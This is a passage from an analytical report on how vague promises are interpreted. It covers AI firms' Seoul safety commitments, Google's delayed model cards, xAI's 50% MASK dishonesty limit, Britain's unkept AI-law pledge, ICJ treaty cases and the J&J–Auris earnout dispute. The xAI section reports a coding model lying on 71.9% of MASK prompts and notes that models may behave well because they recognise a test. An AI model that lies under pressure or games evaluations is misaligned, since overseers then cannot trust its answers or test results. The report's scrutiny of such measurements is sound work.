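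xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows why the group could not simply check for a document. On the day of the deadline, xAI (2025) had a draft framework, which it expected to apply only to "future models not currently in development". A very literal judge could have said that xAI met the deadline. But the draft covered no model that existed or was in training, and The Midas Project reasonably counted xAI among the companies that fell short. xAI had planned to release an updated version within three months, and took more than six.

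The deadline was the firmest part of the commitments, but many companies missed it, and the main penalty was a bad grade. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty eventual signatories still had no published framework ten months after the deadline.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices in general. Adherence to the Seoul commitments is one of 37 indicators in the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

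The institute gathers evidence on each company from public material such as model cards, research papers and benchmark results. It also sends the companies a survey of 34 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblower protections. Seven experts then read the evidence and grade each company from A to F in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They grade against absolute standards, not against the other companies, and choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

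| Company | Score | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The letter grades exaggerate the differences between the companies. A company gets a grade only if its score reaches the full value of that grade, so OpenAI, which had a C+ in the winter edition, missed another by 0.02 with a score of 2.28. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. If the institute had rounded each score to the nearest grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+, and only Mistral would have failed.

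The reliability of those hundredths depends on how far the seven reviewers agreed. Outsiders can't find that out because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could come from seven people who all thought a company mediocre, or from some who admired it and others who didn't. Assuming every reviewer graded every domain and all the grades counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three of its 42 grades had been one step higher. Confidentiality probably helps reviewers be frank about companies they may work with. But the institute could publish the range of grades without saying who gave which, much as Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House commitments, published how often their two scorers disagreed.

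Grades are also not fully comparable with those in earlier editions. The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on serious safety incidents and military use. A company's grade could fall because its conduct got worse or because reviewers now considered military contracts, which no signatory had made promises about in Seoul.

### Silence and advocacy in the grades

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This is surely partly because companies with more safety work to describe are more willing to describe it. But the answers also counted as evidence, and one of the 37 indicators is whether the company took part. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, answered the survey and finished one hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba, which did not. Answering could easily account for that difference.

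When companies say little, the reviewers have to infer. Z.ai had not published a safety framework but received a D- for its frameworks, which the reviewers attributed largely to Chinese regulation. Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul, received an F, although both companies had failed to publish the framework that the commitments called for.

The institute isn't a neutral judge. Another of the indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the institute organised and which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute's politics. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One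 of the seven panelists, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group whose general counsel rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February.

Much of the institute's funding came from a 2021 gift by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Donations don't seem to have made the panel lenient, since Musk was an early donor and his company still received a failing grade. The stronger pressure on groups like these is toward harsh grades, because a campaign for stricter rules benefits from finding that voluntary ones have failed. The best protection against that is to publish the evidence, which the institute does in long appendices, so a company that thinks a grade is unfair can point to the line it disputes.

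Few do so in public. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers like itself, because companies that download its models can build in the safety controls they need, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a handful of companies deciding what is safe. This is a serious argument about how to make AI safe, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still lacked a framework in the summer of 2026 after promising one by February 2025.

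### Whether Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro

The letter grades cover a company's whole record. Two disputes over Google's Gemini models turned on single phrases.

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public for free and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, the report in which it normally describes a model's safety tests. By April 9, according to Fortune (2025), critics were saying that Google had broken both its White House and its Seoul promises.

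Google answered in stages over five months. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said there was no report because the release was "experimental". She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into production. TIME points out that Google had opened the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, a few days earlier.

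The first card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model family. On April 28 Google expanded the card to 17 pages. The longer card reported "significant" though not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

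On August 29, the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Press reports said 60 parliamentarians had signed it, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from the British Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They argued that Google had deployed the model if anyone on the internet could use it, whatever the label. They asked Google to define deployment that way, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the governments and outside groups that tested each model, with dates.

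Google replied, "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments." It told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that it stood by its testing and reporting. It also said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks" as part of their development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It said these include checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and by other outside testers. Google told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the model to the government institute only after the release on March 25.

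The parliamentarians were right that a model hundreds of millions of people can use has been deployed, in any ordinary sense of the word. Google probably didn't invent the "experimental" label as an excuse, since a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* says that an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, "was released as an experimental model only". But if the label decides whether a model counts as deployed, Google can choose when its promises begin to apply.

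Winning that argument doesn't establish a breach, though. The commitments require a company to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. They also require it to report publicly on a model's capabilities and risks, but the wording quoted in the press and the letter sets no deadline. Most readers would expect a safety report to be published with the model, because that is when people start using it. Google could still say that a report published three weeks later met the commitment.

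The case under paragraph VIII is stronger. Journalists asked Google in April whether the government institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer, according to PauseAI's timeline of the affair, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. Google also left this out of the reports it published between April and June. Without saying whether a government was involved, it had not explained how governments are involved, "if at all". Google gave the explanation in August, so the fairest verdict is that it kept this promise five months late.

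The August answer also depends on what counts as a release. Google described the government institute's checks as part of its development process. If the release happened in March, the institute was testing a product already in public use. Google's description fits if the release was the final version, months later.

The signatories had no power to compel an answer, and they had seen only public documents. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The director of its British branch said it had singled out Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool that February, and had declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Still, the letter brought out facts that reporters had failed to get in April.

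### Deep Think and the "material increase"

The second dispute concerned Google's own framework, which commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro.

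The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, which showed the model was "safe to launch". A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that for seven days the public was using a model whose evaluations nobody outside Google had seen. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

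The increase was material on almost any reading, though smaller than the two scores suggest. A mode that reasons for longer should beat the standard model, so the update should be compared with the earlier Deep Think. Google could also have argued that abstract puzzles have little to do with the dangers its framework covers, but *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, its announcement of the update, claimed gold-medal-level results on the written parts of the 2025 international olympiads in physics and chemistry. Chemistry is one of the subjects in which Google looks for dangerous knowledge under the framework.

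Google's first answer, that the underlying model was the same, avoided the question of how much performance had improved. The framework's wording, as Gallagher quotes it, is about what an update brings, whether or not the underlying model changes. The second answer is better, because if Google ran more evaluations before the launch, it did what the framework asked. But it makes the first answer hard to understand, since a company with new evaluations doesn't need to rely on old ones. Gallagher had asked about published evaluations, and whether the framework required Google to publish them is a separate question. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explains how Google measured the update's benchmark scores, which shows readers how capable the model was, but they have to take Google's word on safety.

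### xAI's 50% limit

The second version of xAI's framework, published on August 20, 2025, set an unusually plain numerical limit, which might seem to prevent arguments like these. xAI would deploy a system only if it had a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025).

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model will say things it does not believe. The tester gives the model a reason to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester separately asks the same question neutrally to find out what the model believes. If the model's beliefs are consistent and its answer to the tourist contradicts them, the answer counts as a lie. xAI's rate is the share of questions on which the model lies.

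xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, gives a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the company's coding model. Both figures are in xAI's own documents, and the second is well over the limit.

According to Gallagher, xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but the card never mentions the limit. In it, xAI says it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". xAI suggests that safety training may have raised the rate by teaching the model to answer any request that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited. It based its overall rating of "low risk" on the safety training and on the model being less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields.

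Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher who had assessed AI companies' bug bounties, noticed the breach within weeks. He argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the limit did not depend on a model's capabilities or its use. The text supports his reading, since it refers to "system deployment" without excepting any product, and according to the card, people can use the model for general chat. Coding is also not obviously the safer use. xAI adopted the limit to reduce the risk of losing control of its models, and a coding model that works through long tasks with its own tools has more opportunity to cause that kind of problem than a chatbot does.

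xAI had a better defence that it did not use. The framework's last section says it is "conceivable" that for some types of release the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. The example it gives is a model with hacking abilities that goes only to trusted parties, which is a long way from a coding tool on general sale. But a company could argue that a coding model is a type of release, and an exception this broad could excuse almost any score.

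For the next model, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) again rated the risk as low. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers of its cloud service, gives the model's dishonesty rate as 47% when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not. The model passes with reasoning and fails without it, and the framework does not specify which result counts.

A limit of 50% makes it clear that 71.9% is too high, but it doesn't specify which products it covers, in which settings, or when the company may set it aside. A company that wants to sell a model can interpret any of these points in its own favor, much as it could with "adequate".

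The number still let Stein-Perlman identify the breach from two public documents, whereas nobody outside Google can check the company's second answer about Deep Think. The press took longer to notice. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the case in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. Stein-Perlman told Drew it was concerning that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly".

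He also thought the limit was nearly worthless. MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it would secretly pursue aims of its own. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. And a model can score under 50% without being honest, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions and answered honestly on only 14%.

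The limit remained in place for another ten months. xAI (2025) kept it, with the exception, in the December framework that it wrote to comply with SB 53. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK. xAI also released a mode in which several copies of the model work together. It gave no MASK result for that mode, explaining that the test's instructions interfere with those it gives each copy. By then the framework was legally binding, and anyone enforcing it would have had to decide whether a modified test was still MASK and whether an unmeasured mode could satisfy a numerical limit.

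On June 30, xAI (2026) adopted a new framework with no MASK limit. xAI now decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, and its final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

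## Governments' own pledges: Britain's promised AI law and the treaty duty of good faith

Governments also get to interpret their own vague promises about AI. In July 2024 the British government promised a law governing the developers of the most powerful AI models. Over the next two and a half years its ministers restated the promise several times, usually in a way that made it easier to keep.

On July 17, 2024, King Charles opened a session of Parliament by reading a speech that the newly elected Labour government had written. In it, ministers promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for imposing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models (Euronews, 2024). Labour's election manifesto had made a firmer promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building such models, quoted in the law firm Bird & Bird's commentary, *Labour’s plans for AI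 regulation in the King’s speech*.

By saying "seek", the government committed only to an effort. The word "appropriate" left the content for later, and the sentence has no deadline. UKTN (2024), a technology news site, noted that this was not an explicit commitment to a bill. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the government had listed more than 35 bills but proposed no specific law on AI. Still, parts of the promise were fairly clear. It called for legislation that imposed requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. A voluntary code would not satisfy it, nor would a law aimed only at people who misuse AI.

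### What ministers said next

The promise became more precise in November 2024, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that the government would legislate within the next year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Anyone could check whether the government kept that version, and the year passed without a bill. By June 2025, according to the *Guardian*, ministers were planning a more comprehensive bill, also covering copyright, for the next session of Parliament.

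The next version of the pledge was conditional. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records a February 2026 hearing in which Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee, questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. She recalled that Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, had promised appropriate legislation to address "any gaps" in AI regulation. The word "appropriate" came from the King's Speech, but under this version the government had to legislate only where somebody had found a gap.

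Onwurah asked whether anyone had looked for gaps, since MPs had requested an analysis in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a single review of the whole field. He described one gap that ministers had found, chatbots that fell outside the Online Safety Act, and said they were seeking powers to close it. A law on chatbots may be worth having, but it would do little about the dangers the original pledge targeted.

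By July the government was stressing outcomes over legislation. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked Narayan whether it was satisfactory that the AI Security Institute had no legal power to demand models before release. Narayan replied that legislation was "secondary to the outcome that we want", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had early access to models because of a statute, and that Britain had it from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because the institute was good at its work. He did not rule out a law, but thought anyone proposing one should show that it would work better.

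This is a serious argument, and it may be right if the aim is to have skilled people test models before release. But the pledge was to place requirements on developers, and a government that gets access by consent has not placed any. The access was also less secure than Narayan suggested. Maynard said the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models. Three months later, Narayan said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government for weeks to "retain access".

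In the autumn Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He told a *Politico* event at the Labour Party conference that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the infrastructure to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but is unlikely to commit a crime. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which are the ones British people use.

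In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London on October 12, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". "Necessary" is a stricter test than "appropriate", and ministers decide when a proposed law meets it.

### The cyber security amendment

The government's best claim to have kept its promise of an AI law rests on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about the security of essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment to the bill on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

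Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the same clause as far more sweeping. She wrote that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and punish those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. Smith opposed the clause and objected that the government had introduced it so late that Parliament would hardly have time to examine it.

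If Smith's reading is right, ministers could say that they had sought legislation to place requirements on the developers of powerful models. The claim has some merit, since the King's Speech never specified a separate AI bill. But the clause covers developers because of the services they supply, not because their models are powerful, and it imposes no requirements until a minister uses the power it grants. A company could build a very dangerous model and stay outside the rules as long as no essential service depended on it.

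Ministers did not sound eager to use such powers on frontier models. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, repeats the commitment to pass the cyber bill but does not mention a frontier AI bill. Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that an international agreement would come before any dedicated domestic law.

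On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law. He also feared that Britain would lose access to the newest models.

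Taken literally, that last point is wrong, because California, a US state, has passed one. The fear of losing access is more reasonable. Smith cites research by the policy institute GovAI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. However, Britain reached 7% without a frontier AI law. On this rough comparison, the EU's much broader rules are associated with four more percentage points of delayed or withheld releases, which is a real drawback but not exclusion.

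### Who judged the government

Parliament's committees came closest to giving a verdict. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law on AI "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and demanded immediate action. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, require incident reports or stop a release. Seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to the governing party, so partisanship cannot easily explain the finding.

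Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, questioned Burnham on November 30. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the committee's report had set out many of the principles the prime minister adopted that day. Burnham adopted the idea of independent checks but asked companies to cooperate, whereas the committee wanted legal powers. Kendall (2026), no longer a minister, wrote in *Prepare or decline* that AI had to be a top priority for the government and that this "has not been the case so far".

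On a plain reading, the government had not kept the pledge by December 2026. Twenty-nine months after the speech, no law in force placed requirements specifically on companies that develop the most powerful models, and a senior minister was arguing against passing one. But the pledge had no deadline, and the next general election need not take place until 2029, so ministers can say they still have time to keep it.

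The government has to answer a parliamentary committee's report, usually within two months, but it does not have to agree with it. British courts will not enforce a promise to legislate either. In 2008 the businessman Stuart Wheeler asked the High Court to hold ministers to their promise of a referendum on a European constitution. They had declined to hold one on the Lisbon Treaty, which replaced it, saying that the new treaty was different. Wheeler argued that it was the same in substance. In *R (Wheeler) v Office of the Prime Minister*, the judges held that a promise of this kind lay "in the realm of politics, not of the courts", and added that ordering ministers to introduce a bill would intrude on Parliament. The only penalty for breaking the 2024 promise on AI is political, and it depends on how many voters remember it and care.

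### Japan's whaling and the test of reasonableness

Governments have less freedom when the vague wording is in a treaty and a court can rule on the dispute. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, decided such a case in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

The 1946 whaling convention lets a government license its citizens to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", under whatever conditions it "thinks fit". After the convention's members suspended commercial whaling in the 1980s, Japan continued to catch whales in the Antarctic under research permits. Its second programme there, JARPA II, began in 2005. Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

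The judges held that a government has some discretion over permits, but that whether a programme is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Japan had argued at first that the government issuing a permit decides whether the purpose is scientific, and that a court may step in only if the decision is arbitrary or made in bad faith. By the end of the hearings, Japan had accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable.

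The court then asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether the killings were "for purposes of" that research. To answer the second question, the judges examined whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". They looked at how Japan had chosen its sample sizes and lethal methods, how many whales it actually caught, how long the programme would run, what science the programme had produced and whether its scientists worked with other researchers.

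The judges did this by taking the aims Japan had announced and checking whether its conduct made sense given those aims. They did not define "scientific research", declining either to adopt Australia's proposed four-part definition or to write their own. They also did not try to discover what Japanese officials really wanted, since a programme can be scientific even if officials have several motives for it.

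The court accepted that JARPA II could broadly be described as scientific research, so the outcome depended on the second question. The previous programme had aimed to catch about 400 minke whales a year, and JARPA II raised the target to 850. Japan said the new programme had more ambitious goals, but the court found that the two programmes' goals overlapped considerably. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the scientific review of the first programme was finished. Under the research plan, the sample size could vary widely depending on how small a change in the whale population the scientists wanted to detect, and Japan did not adequately explain the choices that led to 850. Its own expert witness, the Norwegian scientist Lars Walløe, testified that Japanese scientists had not always been clear about how they calculated these numbers. The court also found no evidence that Japan had seriously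 studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods.

The actual catch was further from the plan.

| Species | Planned catch | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850 a year, give or take 10% | 853 in the first season, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50 a year, after a two-year trial | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50 a year, after a two-year trial | None |

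Japan gave reasons for catching fewer whales than it had planned. Activists had obstructed its ships, the main ship could not haul in large fin whales, and Japan had suspended the humpback catch at the request of the chair of the International Whaling Commission. The court did not have to reject any of these reasons, because what counted against Japan was its failure to change the programme's aims or methods in response. One of Japan's main reasons for planning to kill so many whales was to build a model of how several species compete, yet it was catching almost none of two of those species. Japan also argued that a smaller catch could still produce useful results. The judges concluded from this that the original target must have been larger than the research needed.

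By twelve votes to four, the court held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more under that programme. The Japanese judge, Hisashi Owada, dissented. He thought the court should have presumed Japan's good faith and not judged the merits of its science.

This test is promising for words like "adequate" and "appropriate", because a judge can apply it without settling what the words mean in general. It also puts pressure on the party that has the records, since a missing explanation counts against that party. OpenAI would have found this uncomfortable in February 2026, when its reading of its own framework depended on autonomy and it had no robust tests for that. But the test relies on stated aims, so a promiser who expects to face it can state modest or vague ones.

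The judgment did not end the dispute. Japan cancelled its Antarctic catch for one season, then began a new programme in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. Shortly before that, it had excluded disputes over research on marine life from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, so Australia could not bring the same kind of case again. In 2019 Japan left the whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Japan could no longer decide for itself what the convention meant, but it could still limit the court's jurisdiction and leave the convention.

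### The duty to negotiate in good faith

Nuclear disarmament shows how important it is to get a case heard. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states agree to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. This wording is as vague as any in a company's safety framework, since a government can attend meetings for decades and claim to be negotiating.

In a 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons, requested by the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice unanimously found that states must not only pursue negotiations in good faith but "bring to a conclusion" talks leading to nuclear disarmament. On this strict reading, the duty requires a result as well as an effort. An advisory opinion is not binding, however, and the judges did not say which states, if any, were in breach.

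The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, tried to get that answer. In 2014 it filed claims against the nine states that have nuclear weapons or are believed to. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to be sued. In October 2016 the court dismissed the three cases without considering whether anyone had negotiated in good faith. It held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the three governments could not have known that it opposed their conduct specifically. The Marshall Islands had given a speech two months before filing that accused nuclear states in general of failing in their duties, but the court found it too vague to establish a dispute.

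The judges split nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases and eight to eight in the British one, which the president decided with a casting vote. James Crawford, who dissented, thought it was enough that the Marshall Islands had joined one side of a disagreement many states had been having for years. In 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. It now excludes claims about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear states that the treaty recognises have also consented and are parties to the case.

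The court's climate opinion of July 2025 is more encouraging about promises that states write for themselves. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, much as each AI company writes its own safety framework. The judges unanimously held that countries have only limited discretion over these targets, though several governments had argued that the content was up to them. Each target must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, go further than the one before, and be capable of contributing adequately to the agreement's temperature goal. Governments must also make a diligent effort to carry out their targets. But this opinion is advisory too, and it rests on a treaty that already calls for ambitious targets that get stronger over time.

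### Why no court can judge Bletchley or Seoul

The AI declarations are not treaties. At Bletchley, governments "resolved" to support research and encouraged companies to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability". A state can bind itself without a treaty, as the International Court of Justice found in 1974 when it held France to public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the state must intend to be legally bound, and little in the summit texts suggests that governments did.

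Even a binding text would need a court with power over the parties. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and neither the United States nor China has given general consent. It cannot hear cases against companies, so it could not hear a claim that one had broken its Seoul commitments. The General Assembly could ask for an advisory opinion, but the declarations create no duties, so the judges would have to answer from general international law.

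The closest thing to an exception is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which is legally binding on states that ratify it. Britain signed it in September 2024 but had not ratified it by February 2026, when Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw no significant obstacles but extensive work was required. Even under that convention, the parties settle disagreements through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, not in a court. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Independent experts would check developers under his four guardrails, but the announcement didn't propose anyone to check governments.

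## Courts and "efforts" clauses: the Auris robot case and its counterparts

Courts cannot rule on what governments promised at Bletchley and Seoul, but they regularly rule on equally vague promises between businesses. Many commercial contracts contain an efforts clause, in which one side promises a degree of effort rather than a result. A drug company might promise "commercially reasonable efforts" to get a medicine approved, or a brewer its "best efforts" to sell a brand of beer. If the other side thinks the effort fell short, it can sue, and a judge decides whether it did.

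Efforts clauses let a company commit to pursuing a new device without guaranteeing that a regulator will approve it, which would be reckless. Without any promise, the company could shelve the device right after signing.

Efforts clauses matter most in earnouts, where the buyer of a business pays part of the price upfront and the rest only if the business later reaches agreed targets. In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, one of the largest earnout disputes, the judge explained that an earnout helps when the two sides disagree about what a business is worth (Will, 2024). The buyer avoids overpaying, and the seller still collects if the optimistic forecast was right. But after the sale the buyer runs the business, holds the records and saves money if the business misses its targets. An AI company that judges its own safety promise is in much the same position, except that the seller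 of a business can foresee the problem and bargain for protection.

### Whether "best" means more than "reasonable"

Lawyers who negotiate deals rank efforts clauses, with good-faith efforts at the bottom, various kinds of reasonable efforts in the middle and best efforts at the top. But Will noted that Delaware's courts, which hear many of the biggest American corporate disputes, have treated these grades as largely interchangeable, particularly those containing the word "reasonable".

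The leading authority is *Williams v. Energy Transfer*, a 2017 Delaware Supreme Court decision about a failed merger of two pipeline companies. The contract used "commercially reasonable efforts" in one place and "reasonable best efforts" in another, and the court held that both required a party to take all reasonable steps to solve problems and complete the deal. English judges, by contrast, generally expect more of a party that promised "best endeavours" than of one that promised "reasonable endeavours".

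If the adjective in an efforts clause settles so little, the parties have to specify a benchmark for the effort. The Auris contract defined its benchmark unusually carefully.

### The promise to Auris

Auris Health, a start-up founded by the robotic surgery pioneer Frederic Moll, had two robots. Monarch guided a flexible scope through the airways to find lung cancer, and iPlatform was a six-armed system for abdominal surgery. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) had a rival to iPlatform, called Verb, which was about two years behind schedule.

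In February 2019 J&J agreed to buy Auris for $3.4 billion upfront and to pay up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones. Two milestones concerned sales, and the other eight each required a particular clearance from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by a set date.

The efforts clause had three parts:

- J&J would use "commercially reasonable efforts to achieve each of the Regulatory Milestones".
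- Those efforts had to match J&J's "usual practice" for "priority medical device products" of similar commercial potential at a similar stage. In setting them, J&J could take ten factors into account, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval and expected profit.
- J&J could not act with the intention of avoiding an earnout payment, or base a decision on what the payment would cost.

Auris had first asked that J&J's efforts be measured against those of a medical device company of its size. J&J wanted to be measured against its own practice, and assured Auris that its standards were higher than the industry's. Auris agreed, but negotiated for the word "priority" as extra protection.

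The contract did not define a "priority" device. Will used the dictionary meaning, something given superior rank, and then asked which of J&J's own products fit it. J&J could name only one at a similar stage, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, so applying the vague word meant comparing two projects in the same company.

| | Velys | iPlatform |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry inside J&J | None | A head-to-head contest with Verb within weeks of the sale |
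| Combination with another project | None | J&J added Verb's parts and more than 200 of its staff |
| Route to approval | A simple first version with one approved use | J&J insisted on starting with a gastric bypass, a complex operation |
| Staff bonuses | Cash for rapid FDA clearance | New targets that differed from the contract's milestones |

The contest, code-named Project Manhattan, caused much of the harm. Eight surgeons tried seven operations with each robot. Verb had been through years of development, while the iPlatform prototype was a few months old, and more than 80 Auris employees left their normal work to get it ready. They relied on quick fixes that one engineer compared to duct tape and baling wire. Auris's team had little choice, because they believed that J&J would drop the loser.

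iPlatform won, and J&J's leaders then decided to combine it with Verb. Within a year of the merger of the two teams, every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering group had left. Will held that Project Manhattan was enough on its own to breach the contract, because a priority device would not have to fight a costly battle merely to survive.

### What the internal records proved

To outsiders, J&J seemed to be investing heavily in surgical robots. Most of the evidence against it came from its own files, which the sellers obtained because a party to an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other side. The trial lasted ten days, with 32 witnesses and more than 6,000 exhibits.

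In the most damaging exchange, in the autumn of 2019, J&J's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, asked why the combined robot was valued lower than the two separate ones. The chief financial officer replied that the figures still assumed J&J would pay all the Auris milestones. Ashley McEvoy, who ran the medical devices business, then told Gorsky that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with contingent payment". Gorsky approved the next steps. Other documents predicted that combining the robots would delay the launch by a year, so J&J's leaders knew that the plan would make the milestones harder to meet and that this would save money.

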